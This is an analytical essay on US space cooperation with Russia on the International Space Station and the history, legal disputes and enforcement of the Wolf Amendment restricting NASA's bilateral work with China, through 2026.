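Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014. The next month, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted work on the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that the Americans could send their astronauts up by trampoline. Russia nevertheless continued to sell NASA seats on its Soyuz spacecraft.

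Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the partnership much more severely. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space corporation Roscosmos, threatened to end cooperation on the station in response to Western sanctions. He lost his post in July, the same month that NASA and Roscosmos signed an agreement for Russians to fly on American spacecraft and Americans on Soyuz without payment.

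The seat exchange protects the station if one kind of spacecraft is grounded or has to leave early. In July 2026, for instance, the American Anil Menon went up on a Soyuz with two Russians. Andrei Fedyaev, a Russian, was already aboard, having arrived on a SpaceX craft with two Americans and a French astronaut. If either crew had to go home, at least one American and one Russian would remain to run both halves of the station. Such a deal is also easier to defend during a war than a cash payment. NASA had gone back to its old rule of no exchange of funds because it no longer needed to buy seats.

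In April 2023 Russia committed to the station until at least 2028. Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, said the United States was "completely at odds" with Vladimir Putin's aggression. Digital Trends reported his view that astronauts and cosmonauts nevertheless worked together "without a hitch".

The two countries cooperated despite considerable mistrust. When American officials relaxed the export rules for certain spacecraft parts, they let companies ship them without a licence to countries other than China, Russia and Venezuela, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. American firms could not freely send some of their components to Russia, even though Russian cosmonauts could ride in American spacecraft. These policies are largely consistent, because a passenger learns how to live in a spacecraft and use its equipment but does not learn enough to copy its parts.

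Contact between senior officials also became rare. The heads of NASA and Roscosmos met in person for the first time in more than seven years when Dmitry Bakanov, the new head of Roscosmos, visited the United States in the summer of 2025 (Isachenkov, 2025, *Russia’s space chief visits Washington for first face-to-face talks*).

### Late 2026

NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, went to Baikonur for Menon's launch in July 2026 and met Bakanov there. Bakanov announced that Russia would support the station through 2030, two years longer than it had promised and in line with the other partners. NASA confirmed his account to SpacePolicyOnline.com. The office of Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, said the two countries had also worked out a joint programme to end the station's flight in late 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations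 Through 2030* (2026).

The commitment was less firm than the headlines suggested. The blog Behind the Black quotes Bakanov as saying the sides had agreed "in principle" and that it was too early to give a date for a formal legal agreement.

The two agencies have also described the seat exchange differently. Bakanov said it would last as long as the station, and Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС* reports that he said Russia had extended it to 2030 at the Americans' request. But Dana Weigel, who manages the station for NASA, said in August that the agencies usually arrange such flights a year to 18 months ahead, according to Sputnik's *美航空航天局计划将与俄航天集团的交叉飞行协议延长一年至一年半* (2026). Both accounts can be true if the agencies intend to continue until 2030 but sign for a few flights at a time. Lenta.ru's *НАСА и «Роскосмос» продлили соглашение о перекрестных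 полетах на МКС* (2026) reported that a NASA spokesman, Joshua Finch, confirmed another extension in November. NASA has assigned the cosmonaut Arutyun Kiviryan to a SpaceX flight due no earlier than spring 2027.

The most serious dispute in 2026 was over air leaking from a tunnel at the end of the station's Russian half. The tunnel has leaked for several years. NASA told Congress in March that the leaks had stopped, but they came back. In June, five of the seven people aboard took shelter in their SpaceX craft while the other two prepared for major repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant instead. The agencies still disagree about how dangerous the leaks are. NASA can't dictate how Roscosmos repairs a Russian module, so an American crew has to accept the result or leave the station.

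### Was this cooperation between rivals?

In 1993 the Clinton administration mostly did not see Russia's gains from cooperation as American losses. Its officials feared Russian weakness more than Russian strength. They wanted Russia's engineers to have work and its reforms to succeed, so they counted part of Russia's gain as a gain for the United States. In Grieco's formula, k is the weight a state gives to the gap between its partner's gains and its own. For the United States k was very low, and for the salaries of rocket engineers it may even have been negative, which Grieco ruled out.

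The export controls and the protests about funding a former enemy's industry show that some distrust remained. Russia still had its nuclear weapons. But its government was poor, friendly and eager to join Western institutions, and nobody expected it to overtake the United States in space. We can therefore learn little from the station's founding about whether two well-matched rivals would agree to build one.

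By 2022 Russia and the United States were rivals by any ordinary definition, since Washington was arming the country that Russia was invading. The station's evidence about rivals comes from these later years, and it concerns whether they will *end* a joint project they already have.

The relative-gains formula helps explain why they did not. Suppose that leaving would wreck the station and each side would lose 20. The gap between their losses is zero, so leaving is worth −20 to each government, whatever weight k it puts on the gap. If instead one side would lose 10 and its rival 20, leaving is worth −10 + 10k to the first side, which is positive when k is above 1. A sufficiently hostile government would then accept its own loss to inflict a larger one on its rival. Dependence therefore discourages rivals from leaving most effectively when both would lose about the same amount.

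These numbers are invented, and between 2011 and 2020 the real position was lopsided, because Russia could have kept American astronauts on the ground. It did not do so after the Crimea sanctions. Its own loss would not have been small, since it would have given up the payments for their seats and, quite possibly, the use of the American half of the station.

Other factors may also help explain why the station partnership has lasted. The station has little military value, so neither government had much to fear from the other's share of the benefits, and Powell's version of the theory predicts cooperation in such cases. The station also lets Russia appear as an equal of the United States, which few of its other space activities still do. Yet these reasons also apply to other civilian projects that did not survive. In 2022 the European Space Agency ended its joint Mars rover mission with Russia,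 at considerable cost to itself, but continued to work with Russia on the station. The rover was still on Earth, while the station had a crew who needed both the Russian and American halves to work. One comparison can't prove the point, but it suggests that dependence did more to preserve the partnership than goodwill or low military risk.

That dependence is due to end after 2030. Russia plans its own orbital station, with new versions of Soyuz and its cargo ships to serve it, according to Interfax's *Russia's foreign partners in ISS project extend station's operations until 2030* (2026). Isaacman said his talks at Baikonur had touched on technical standards that both countries could use on their future stations. Common standards would allow their spacecraft to dock, as they did in 1975, but neither country would then need the other to keep its crew in orbit.

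## How NASA came to be barred from working with China, 1988–2013

In September 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let American companies send satellites to China for launch. The Space Shuttle had stopped carrying commercial satellites after the loss of Challenger in 1986, other launchers were scarce, and China's Long March rockets were cheap. NASA had no part in these deals. Companies such as Hughes and Loral built the satellites, and a Chinese state company sold the launches.

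Chinese launch crews did not need to see inside the American satellites, because a satellite connects to its rocket at an interface, much as Apollo connected to Soyuz. But in the 1990s several Long March rockets failed with American-built satellites aboard, and the customers, who needed the rockets to work, had a strong commercial reason to help find out why.

### How a failure review passes on know-how

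On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite that Loral had built, crashed just after lift-off from the Xichang launch centre. It was the new rocket's first commercial launch. *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, a chapter of the House Select Committee's 1999 Cox Report, counts the crash as the third failure in 38 months of a Long March carrying an American-built satellite.

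The insurers of Apstar 1A, the next satellite due to fly on a Long March 3B, wanted more than the Chinese investigators' own account, so they pressed the Chinese launch company into setting up an Independent Review Committee of Western aerospace engineers, including some from Loral and Hughes.

Such a review can pass on know-how even if nobody hands over a drawing. It typically runs as follows:

1. The rocket's builders present the flight data and their explanation of the failure.
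2. The reviewers check whether the explanation fits all the data and ask about anything it leaves out.
3. They suggest other faults that could have produced the same data, and tests that would tell these faults apart.
4. They recommend changes to the design, manufacture and testing of the rocket.

Asking the builders a good question is a form of advice, because it shows them where an experienced engineer would look. The builders also learn a method of diagnosis from the suggested tests, which they can use again on a different rocket or on a missile.

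The Intelsat committee examined the rocket's guidance system, a technology that ballistic missiles also need. The committee's report went to China without an American export licence. After a Pentagon analyst discovered what the committee was doing, the government assessed the damage and referred the matter to the Justice Department.

The House Select Committee reports that one interagency team concluded the review may have helped China find the true cause of the crash sooner. The team also found that the advice could reinforce Chinese design and test practices and make the rockets more reliable. It worried most that exposure to "Western diagnostic processes" could improve all of China's missiles and rockets.

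Critics of Apollo–Soyuz had made a similar argument about NASA's management methods, but the case was stronger here because the Intelsat reviewers were helping to find a fault in a rocket. Even so, the team described only what may have happened and did not identify a Chinese missile that had improved.

This could happen without anyone at Loral wanting to help the Chinese military. A satellite company wants a reliable rocket and affordable insurance, and it loses nothing when its rocket supplier gains. A government worries about relative gains, and the export licence was supposed to bring that concern into the decision.

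### The Cox Report and its critics

The affair became a political scandal in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service, press reports alleged that President Clinton had undermined the investigation that February by waiving sanctions for another satellite, Chinasat-8. The waiver allowed the export of assistance similar to that under investigation. One newspaper also suggested a political motive, because no other individual had given the Democratic National Committee as much money for the 1996 election as Loral's chairman.

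A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, investigated. Its members, from both parties, unanimously approved a classified report on 30 December 1998, and a public version followed in 1999. They concluded that China's acquisition of American technology over the previous 20 years had harmed national security, and that the harm went beyond satellite launches. The Congressional Research Service's *China* notes that at least three classified studies had reportedly also found harm.

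The Chinese side published a rebuttal in July 1999, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted online (FAS, 1999). It disputed the claim that American experts had led Chinese engineers to the cause of the Intelsat crash. It also argued that coupled loads analysis, the calculation of how a rocket and its satellite shake each other in flight, does not reveal the satellite maker's secrets. The maker supplies only a simplified mechanical model, which the launch side connects to a model of the rocket, and nobody can reconstruct the satellite's real structure from the simplified model.

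This is a fair point about satellites, but it doesn't answer the worry about rockets. An engineer who learns to do the calculation better can apply it to a missile and its warhead without knowing anything about the satellite.

John Holdren, President Barack Obama's science adviser, later made a more persuasive criticism of claims like those in the Cox Report. He did not deny that unwelcome transfers had occurred, but he told a congressional hearing in 2011 that people could exaggerate their importance by assuming that China would never have solved the problem alone. A transfer usually brings a capability forward, he said, but not always by much. This fits the American agencies' own finding that China may have found the fault "more quickly", in which case the review only saved it time.

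Chinese rockets did become more reliable. After the failures of 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 28 successful launches in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service. If one launch in ten had still been failing, the chance of such a run would have been about 5% (0.9^28). But Chinese engineers had strong reason to fix their rockets after three public failures, and they might have succeeded without the committee's help.

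Some American politicians claimed far more. At the 2011 hearing, Representative Dana Rohrabacher said that nine out of ten Chinese rockets failed before the Americans helped and nine out of ten worked afterwards. The first figure is hard to believe, because no insurer would have offered ordinary commercial cover on a rocket that failed that often.

### Satellites become munitions

Four companies eventually settled with the government over their dealings with China. The Congressional Research Service lists fines of $13 million for Lockheed Martin in 2000, $20 million for Loral in 2002, and $32 million for Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, in early 2003. The settlements resolved disputes about what the companies had exported without permission, but did not establish how much the exports had helped Chinese missiles.

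In the autumn of 1998, before the Cox committee had approved its report, Congress passed a defence act that moved satellite export licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, with effect from 15 March 1999. This put satellites back on the munitions list, which covers military goods whose export the State Department controls, so a commercial communications satellite needed the same kind of licence as a weapon. American-built satellites soon stopped flying on Chinese rockets.

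The same act required the president to certify that each export of missile-related equipment to China would not harm the American launch industry or measurably improve China's missiles or space rockets, even indirectly. One White House certification covered a machine for grinding cosmetic pigments and another for making tent poles. Both were dual-use, since similar machines can process rocket propellant ingredients or wind rocket casings.

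NASA came under a similar rule, *42 USC 2475a*, which requires assurance that certain NASA agreements with China will not improve Chinese missile or launch capabilities. It also requires yearly audits of how the agency handles technical information. A proposal to exchange earthquake data could meet the first requirement, because the rule concerns what a project would give China. The later Wolf Amendment barred bilateral work by default, whatever its content.

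### Outside the station, with a brief opening

China did not help build the International Space Station. Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* (2013) reports that China sought to join about a decade earlier and that the United States rebuffed it. Congress didn't pass the Wolf Amendment until 2011, so it can't have been the reason.

The article gives no reason for the refusal. The main one was probably American concern about technology transfer, since the request came only a few years after the Cox Report and station partners had to know a good deal about one another's hardware. This is an inference, made without the internal papers. It may also have mattered that NASA needed China less than it had needed Russia in 1993. When China launched its first astronaut in October 2003, Russia already supplied the station with crew capsules, cargo ships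 and engines.

Relations then warmed a little. After President George W. Bush and President Hu Jintao met in 2006, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, went to China for exploratory talks. The two sides set up working groups on Earth science and space science in 2007. In November 2009, President Barack Obama and Hu said in a joint statement that they looked forward to expanding talks on space science and starting a dialogue on human spaceflight. Griffin's successor, Charles Bolden, visited China in October 2010 to pursue these discussions.

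Very little came of these talks. Bolden told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs at its hearing *Efforts to Transfer America's Leading Edge Science to China* (2011) that NASA had more than 500 active agreements with 120 countries, but had signed only one with a Chinese body, the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Under that agreement, the two sides exchanged measurements of the Earth's shape and movement to help predict and monitor natural disasters. This was even more modest than the Dryden–Blagonravov agreement of 1962, which planned joint satellite experiments.

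Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, learned of Bolden's trip from the press. He also found out that Holdren had spent 21 days in China on three visits in one year. Wolf thought the administration was telling Congress too little about what it was discussing there, and he used the next funding bill to stop the talks.

### What the 2011 text forbids

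The first version of the Wolf Amendment was section 1340 of Public Law 112-10, a funding act of 15 April 2011. The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) reproduces it in full. The section has two parts and is two sentences long.

Under the section, "none of the funds" in that part of the act may go towards the forbidden activities. It is therefore an appropriations rider, like the 1963 rider on joint Moon landings, and lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress has kept renewing it, most recently in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*.

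The Wolf Amendment binds two agencies, NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Holdren directed. Other departments could continue to work with China. The ban also reaches universities and companies through NASA's grants. NASA told them in its *Grant Information Circular* that the ban applied to a grant's main recipient and to subrecipients at any level.

The ban applies well before anyone signs an agreement. The agencies may not "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" a bilateral policy, programme, order or contract, so an official who drafts a proposal for a joint satellite is already doing prohibited planning.

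The ban covers any arrangement to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company. UMBC's *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activities with China*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that NASA counts a company as Chinese-owned if the Chinese state owns it or if it is incorporated under Chinese law. A private firm registered in Shanghai is therefore covered even if the state holds no shares in it.

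The largest gap in the ban comes from the word "bilateral," which left NASA staff free to sit with Chinese delegates on multilateral bodies such as the United Nations committee on the peaceful uses of outer space. Justice Department lawyers also read the word as covering only arrangements that were in some sense cooperative. OSTP could therefore help review Chinese purchases of American companies, even if the review ended in a contract that imposed security conditions on the buyer.

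NASA's circular applies the ban even to arrangements in which no money changes hands, because the agency's staff would still spend paid time on them. NASA therefore could not get around the ban by following Frutkin's rule that each partner pays its own way.

The second part extends the ban to spending on "the hosting of official Chinese visitors" at facilities that NASA owns or uses. The text doesn't define "official", although many Chinese scientists work for state institutes.

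The 2011 version made an exception only for activities that Congress specifically authorized in a later law. The science agreement that the two governments signed in 1979 and renewed in January 2011 did not qualify, because it predated that version.

Later versions added an exception for talks that NASA certified in advance. Physics Today describes how Bolden used it in the autumn of 2013 to meet Bai Chunli, the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Beijing. NASA had to notify Congress at least 30 days ahead. It had to certify that the talks would not harm American national security or economic interests, and that the officials Bolden would meet had no direct involvement in human rights violations. The meeting could then cover one narrow subject, resuming a suspended exchange of data on the Himalayas.

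The security test, like the older export rules, concerns what China might gain from a meeting. The human rights test writes linkage into law by making a meeting depend on an official's record of abuses, which has no bearing on whether Himalayan data is sensitive.

### Wolf's reasons

Wolf gave his reasons at the November 2011 hearing and in an October 2013 letter to Bolden, which Congress printed in its record. One was espionage. He told the hearing that the FBI considered China's spying more aggressive than the KGB's had been. In the letter, he said that 16 of the 19 trade-secret espionage cases brought under Obama had involved Chinese nationals spying for Chinese institutions. NASA worked on several of the technologies the White House had named as likely targets.

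Wolf also objected that the People's Liberation Army ran China's space programme, citing a forthcoming report that the military controlled all but 13 of China's roughly 70 satellites. American officials had faced the same difficulty with the Soviet Union. Wolf's worry about China's pace was almost purely about relative gains. China had gone from its first crewed flight to launching parts of a space station in about ten years, and he did not want the United States to lose the advantage it had won in the Cold War.

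He spent most of his testimony on human rights. He described a visit to a Beijing prison in 1991, where he saw about 30 demonstrators from Tiananmen Square making socks for export, and he brought a pair with him. He spoke of jailed bishops, of Tibetan monks and nuns who had set themselves on fire, and of executed prisoners whose organs were sold. He also condemned Chinese arms sales to Sudan during the killings in Darfur.

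Better technical safeguards, such as sealed instruments or narrow interfaces, would have met only some of these objections. They can limit espionage, but they can't make a partner's government less repressive. Wolf wrote in 2013 that he supported limits on new collaboration until China improved its human rights record and reduced its spying and cyberattacks, but section 1340 didn't specify which improvements would be enough to end the ban.

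Bolden and Holdren cited the Soviet precedent in reply. Bolden said the United States had flown with the Soviet Union in 1975, when the two had nuclear missiles pointed at each other. He said he knew of no documented case in which a NASA agreement had transferred technology that gave another country an advantage. Rohrabacher cited the Cox Report in response, and Holdren asked whether its cases had involved NASA or only private companies.

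Rohrabacher conceded the distinction but argued that NASA's projects usually led to contacts between companies. That may be true, but the launch cases arose because American firms depended on Chinese rockets and had an interest in fixing them. Agencies that exchange measurements of the Earth's crust have no reason to inspect each other's guidance systems. The Cox Report is therefore good evidence against letting companies review Chinese rocket failures, but much weaker evidence against joint science.

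### The constitutional dispute of 2011

Between 6 and 10 May 2011, Holdren's office, OSTP, took part in two sets of talks with Chinese officials in Washington and gave a dinner for them. The law, passed less than a month earlier, appeared to forbid this. In one set of talks, on innovation policy, the Americans pressed China to drop rules that discriminated against foreign companies. Nine employees worked on the events, which cost about $3,500 in total, including the dinner.

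The Justice Department defended the talks in an opinion dated 19 September. Its lawyers reasoned that the Constitution gives the president sole charge of diplomacy, including who speaks for the country, on what subject and when. Congress may refuse money for many things, they argued, but it may not use its control of spending to direct diplomacy indirectly. They concluded that section 1340 could not stop Holdren, who was acting as the president's agent, from meeting Chinese officials, preparing for the meetings or giving his guests small gifts and meals.

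The lawyers thought Congress could still use the section to block work that was not diplomatic, including much of the work of carrying out an agreement. For example, Congress could refuse to fund OSTP's work with American businesses on how to meet energy-efficiency targets, even if the targets came from an agreement with China.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sided with Wolf. GAO's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011), published on 11 October, found that OSTP had violated both section 1340 and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. OSTP did not deny that the ban covered its activities, but argued that applying it to them was unconstitutional. GAO declined to rule on that argument, saying that a law passed by Congress and signed by the president deserves a heavy presumption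 of validity and that only the courts could decide otherwise. It knew of no court that had considered the section.

The two bodies were answering different questions, and each supported the branch of government it served. Two days before the November hearing, OSTP reported the violation, as the act required, but repeated that it disagreed. A wilful breach can be a crime, but GAO's witness understood that the Justice Department had never prosecuted one. Congress had a more practical option in cutting OSTP's budget. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* reports that House appropriators approved only $3 million for the office, down from $6.6 million, and cited its "disregard" for the ban.

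The dispute mattered less for joint missions than it might seem. Even on the Justice Department's reading, the president is free only to hold talks with China and prepare for them. Building an instrument for a Chinese spacecraft is hardly diplomacy, so Congress could still forbid NASA to pay for it.

NASA had obeyed at once. It suspended its agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and cancelled all planned visits. As a result, it lost direct access to data from Chinese stations that track satellites with lasers and compare radio signals across long distances to measure movements of the Earth.

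### The Kepler conference

In 2013 NASA applied the ban to people the law did not cover. Its Ames Research Center in California was due to host a conference from 4 to 8 November on discoveries by Kepler, a space telescope that searched for planets around other stars. In late September the organizers turned away six Chinese scientists. Ames told applicants by email that federal law forbade it to host "any citizens of the People's Republic of China" at a conference on NASA property.

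No such law existed. The email had confused section 1340 with a temporary security measure. Earlier in 2013 the authorities had arrested a Chinese contractor from NASA's Langley Research Center as he tried to leave the country. His computer turned out to hold nothing sensitive, but at Wolf's urging Bolden stopped issuing new passes to people from certain countries while NASA reviewed its checks. Physics Today's *NASA will let banned Chinese scientists reapply for conference* (2013) puts the number at eight. NASA had apparently lifted the measure by the time the organizers acted on it.

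Several prominent American astronomers, including Debra Fischer of Yale and Geoff Marcy of Berkeley, said they would boycott the meeting. Alan Boss, one of its chairs, called the consequences of the law "deplorable", according to Space War's *NASA ban on Chinese scientists inaccurate*.

Wolf himself corrected NASA in a letter to Bolden on 8 October. He wrote that the law "primarily restricts bilateral, not multilateral" meetings and activities, and that it placed no limits on individual Chinese citizens unless they were acting as official representatives of their government. Bolden blamed middle managers at Ames, and NASA invited the six to apply again. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported in *Row over NASA's China ban should be wake-up call* (2013) that a federal government shutdown that month had caused delays, and that the organizers saw little chance the scientists would pass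 security checks in time.

Wolf was right about his own text, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban* argued that he was still responsible for its effects. Gregory Kulacki, the group's China specialist, told Physics Today that people were afraid to pursue even uncontroversial science because they did not understand how far the ban went. American scientists had similarly censored themselves over Soviet projects in the 1980s, and NASA staff had been wary of Chinese contacts before 2011. The ban gave them more reason to be wary, because a manager who wrongly turned a visitor away risked some embarrassment, while OSTP had faced losing more than half its budget over talks and a dinner that cost $3,500.

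## The Wolf Amendment in practice, 2013 to 2026

NASA kept up limited contact with China after the Kepler affair. By early 2026 it had used the ban's exception for certified contacts fewer than 50 times, according to *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, which the House Select Committee on China published on 14 May 2026. The certifications covered conferences, bilateral meetings and a little joint work in science and aeronautics. Some contacts also ran through the United Nations, or through parts of the American government that the ban doesn't bind.

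### The contacts that took place

China landed Chang'e-4 on the far side of the Moon on 3 January 2019, the first landing there. NASA wanted to study the dust that a lander's engine throws up, because it could damage equipment near a future landing site. The Chinese space agency gave NASA the planned time and coordinates of the landing, and NASA shared information about the path of its Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. The orbiter was in the wrong place to observe the landing but photographed the site at the end of January.

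NASA said it had the required approvals from Congress. The two agencies also agreed to present any significant findings at a United Nations meeting in Vienna that February, and NASA put its data in a public archive. Other countries could therefore have had everything China received from the observations.

Between January and March 2021, NASA and the Chinese space agency exchanged orbital data to reduce the risk of a collision at Mars. China's Tianwen-1 reached the planet that February, joining several American orbiters. Operators predict collisions from ephemerides, tables of where each spacecraft will be at each moment. Around the Earth, radar and telescopes supply much of this information, but at Mars each operator depends largely on the others' data. NASA had similar arrangements with the European, Indian and Emirati operators at Mars, and described the exchange with China as limited and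 in line with normal practice.

Access to lunar samples took longer. Chang'e-5 brought back about 1.7 kilograms in December 2020, from a younger lava plain than any the Apollo crews had sampled. American scientists who depended on NASA grants could not simply ask to borrow some, because a loan from a Chinese state body is a bilateral arrangement. In late 2023 NASA certified to Congress that researchers it funded could apply for samples from this mission only. In April 2025 China named seven foreign institutions to receive loans, including Brown University and Stony Brook University. The United States lent no Apollo samples in return, whereas the American and Soviet agencies had traded samples in 1971.

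Most collision warnings in Earth orbit did not go through NASA. The American military, which the ban doesn't cover, tracks objects in orbit and warns other operators, including Chinese ones. In December 2021, China wrote to the United Nations to complain that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid American Starlink satellites. In October 2025, Alvin Drew, who directed NASA's work on space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney that the Chinese space agency had just warned NASA directly of a possible collision and offered to move its own satellite. He said it was the first time China had done so.

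All four kinds of contact resemble the Dryden–Blagonravov agreement of 1962 more than Apollo–Soyuz. The partners exchanged measurements or samples but did not design anything together. A rival can learn almost nothing about how to build a spacecraft from an orbital prediction, so these contacts show that the exception can work for low-risk cases, but not what would happen in a larger project.

### Stranded in orbit, November 2025

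The three astronauts of Shenzhou-20 were due to leave China's space station on 5 November 2025, and their replacements had already arrived. Chinese officials postponed the return after the crew found tiny cracks in a window of their capsule, probably caused by a piece of debris. On 14 November the three came home in Shenzhou-21, the craft that had brought their replacements. The new crew had only the damaged capsule until China launched an uncrewed spacecraft, Shenzhou-22, on 25 November to replace it.

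China did not ask for American help and turned out not to need it. If it had needed help, the most obvious rescue ship would have been SpaceX's Dragon. Dragon could not have docked, because China's docking mechanism belongs to the family of Russian designs that grew out of Apollo–Soyuz, while Dragon uses a newer system. The Chinese astronauts' pressure suits would not have fitted Dragon's seats and air connections either. The United States and China, the two countries best able to launch a rescue, had no way to rescue each other's crews, fifty years after Apollo and Soyuz docked to show that two rivals could.

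The ban did not cause this incompatibility. China first docked two spacecraft in November 2011, seven months after the ban became law, with hardware it had designed years before. But the ban has made the problem harder to fix, because NASA may not spend money even on planning a joint system with China. The partners in the International Space Station published a common docking standard in 2010, and China could build to it without permission. However, no agency would readily trust a crew to two mechanisms that had never been tested together, and Apollo–Soyuz needed six major joint tests.

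The 30 days' notice to Congress would also have been too slow in an emergency, since the Shenzhou-20 crew came home only nine days late. The government would probably have got around this through the Pentagon or the president's own diplomats, so a telephone call would have been possible. But the hardware would have required years of permitted contact beforehand.

### Renewal, and a search for suspect papers

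Congress renewed the ban in January 2026 as section 526 of Public Law 119-74. The House passed the package containing it by 397 votes to 28, the Senate passed it by 82 to 15, and President Donald Trump signed it on 23 January (Kiraly and Koeppel, 2026, *NASA is funded. Now what?*). These margins are weak evidence of support for the ban itself, because the package combined three funding bills and many members were voting to save NASA's science budget from deep cuts.

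Congress may adopt a stricter version of the Wolf Amendment. Jalopnik's *Senate Lays Out Its Biggest Plans For NASA In Years* reports that a Senate committee approved a NASA authorization bill in 2026 that would bar the agency from cooperating with China and keep Chinese officials out of its centres. An authorization act can set lasting policy, so the ban might no longer depend on yearly renewal.

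Meanwhile, two committee chairmen had begun to ask whether universities were obeying the ban. In February 2026, Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to NASA about a paper that acknowledged NASA funding and whose authors all worked at Stanford or in China. The House committee then searched for similar papers.

Its staff worked as follows:

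1. They queried Dimensions, a commercial database of scientific publications, for papers from 2015 onwards that named NASA in their funding notes and whose authors worked only at American and Chinese institutions.
2. They read the author lists to confirm that each paper was bilateral.
3. They read the funding notes and kept papers that cited a NASA grant number or stated that NASA had funded the work. Papers that merely used NASA data dropped out.
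4. They excluded papers with very long author lists, as in particle physics, where two names on the same paper may belong to people who have never met.

The analysis found more than 2,000 papers over ten years, and the review narrowed these to "hundreds" of possible violations. The committee did not give an exact number, but if "hundreds" means between 200 and 999, the review excluded at least half of the papers. The committee also did not say how many papers NASA had funded in total, so its figures don't show whether the problem is common or rare.

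It compared the hundreds of papers with the fewer than 50 certifications and concluded that many activities had probably gone ahead without one. That may well be true, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a certification covers a planned activity, while a single project can produce ten papers. Nearly all the certifications were also for events and exchanges that NASA itself took part in, so the gap may mostly show that universities never thought to ask for certification.

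### What a shared byline can prove

Under NASA's guidance, a paper written only by authors at American and Chinese institutions is a bilateral activity, so NASA money may not be used to support it. Anybody can check the author list. The paper's funding note is good but not conclusive evidence of whether NASA money supported the work, because scientists often thank every organization that has supported them. Neither shows whether anything useful passed to China.

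The committee argued that a co-author usually learns what a published paper leaves out, such as the failed experiments, adjustments and workarounds that would save another laboratory months of effort. Kraft made the same argument about know-how in 1978, but he used it to show that Apollo–Soyuz was safe. The argument is strongest for experiments that two groups do side by side, and weaker for some of the committee's own examples, such as papers on tides or air pollution, where one author may have contributed a calculation by email. By the same reasoning, the American author also learns from the Chinese one.

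Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises research institutions, found gaps in the method. A search of author lists and funding notes would flag a scientist who did all the work at an American university, took a job in China, and then published with both addresses on the paper. It could easily flag another who spent half her time on a NASA grant and the other half on an unrelated project with Chinese colleagues. The committee had included a case of the first kind among its "ambiguous" examples, involving two researchers at Texas A&M University who also listed Chinese institutions, without establishing when each of them had worked where.

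The law firm also questioned whether universities had fair warning. The text of the ban mentions China and Chinese-owned companies, and NASA's guidebook for grant applicants did not say until February 2021 that this included Chinese universities. The committee had anticipated this objection, noting that NASA had posted answers to common questions since 2013. The objection has some merit for older papers, including three 2020 papers among the five that the committee singled out as risks to national security. It is much weaker for the main list of 12 examples, 11 of which appeared in 2022 or later.

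Other cases depend on what "bilateral" means. Northwestern University tells its researchers that adding authors from a third country generally makes a paper multilateral, so NASA may fund it. A scientist in Houston and a Chinese military radar laboratory could therefore probably have made their 2019 paper acceptable by adding a Japanese coauthor, though this would not have reduced what the laboratory learned. The paper's only Japanese connection was satellite data, and the committee could not say whether that made it multilateral.

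The committee's best evidence came from checking a paper against other records. After the February letter, NASA reviewed a grant to Arizona State University on which Stanford was a partner. By the committee's account, NASA found that the university had repeatedly certified, apparently falsely, that the project involved no Chinese collaboration, and that a Stanford researcher had not disclosed a post at a centre belonging to China's main nuclear weapons complex. In an earlier case, the University of Delaware settled a civil claim in December 2024 over a professor's undisclosed ties to the Chinese government while he worked on a NASA grant, though a settlement isn't a finding of guilt. Both cases rest on what people failed to declare, and co-authorship at most prompted the inquiry. The committee notes that federal investigators use publication records as leads.

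In the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026), John Moolenaar said NASA had cooperated throughout and acknowledged that it needed to improve. The agency had set up a research security office and was changing its grant terms and monitoring tools, as Payload's *NASA-Funded Research May Create Chinese Security Risk, Report Says* also reported. Moolenaar's account is the committee's version of NASA's position, and NASA had good reason to be agreeable to a body that could affect its funding.

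In an appendix, the committee rebutted arguments that universities had been making to it for some time. The universities held that co-authorship is not the same as collaboration, that colleagues sometimes add a scientist's name without asking, and that research meant for open publication can't be secret. On the second point, the committee replied persuasively that scientists who did not contribute to a paper should have it corrected and stop listing it in grant applications. On the first, Ropes & Gray noted that the committee called NASA's guidance on co-authorship "clear" but also asked NASA to clarify many grey areas. The committee was more careful than the headlines, describing each paper as a "potential compliance concern" that needs further inquiry.

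### The budget office's proposed rule

On 29 May 2026, two weeks after the committee's report, the White House Office of Management and Budget and 41 other departments and agencies proposed to rewrite the rules for federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). One provision would ban "covered foreign collaborations" in every federal assistance programme. Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Federal Assistance Regulations* describes this as an extension of the Wolf Amendment, and Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026) explains that it would also cover countries and entities other than China. A cancer researcher with a federal grant could then face limits like those on a NASA-funded astronomer.

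The budget office wanted the rule to take effect on 1 October. Congress blocked it with section 157 of a temporary funding law that Trump signed on 2 September. According to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026), that section bars the office from issuing the rule, or any substantially similar one, through 11 December. Such temporary laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the act that froze the wider rule also kept the Wolf Amendment in force.

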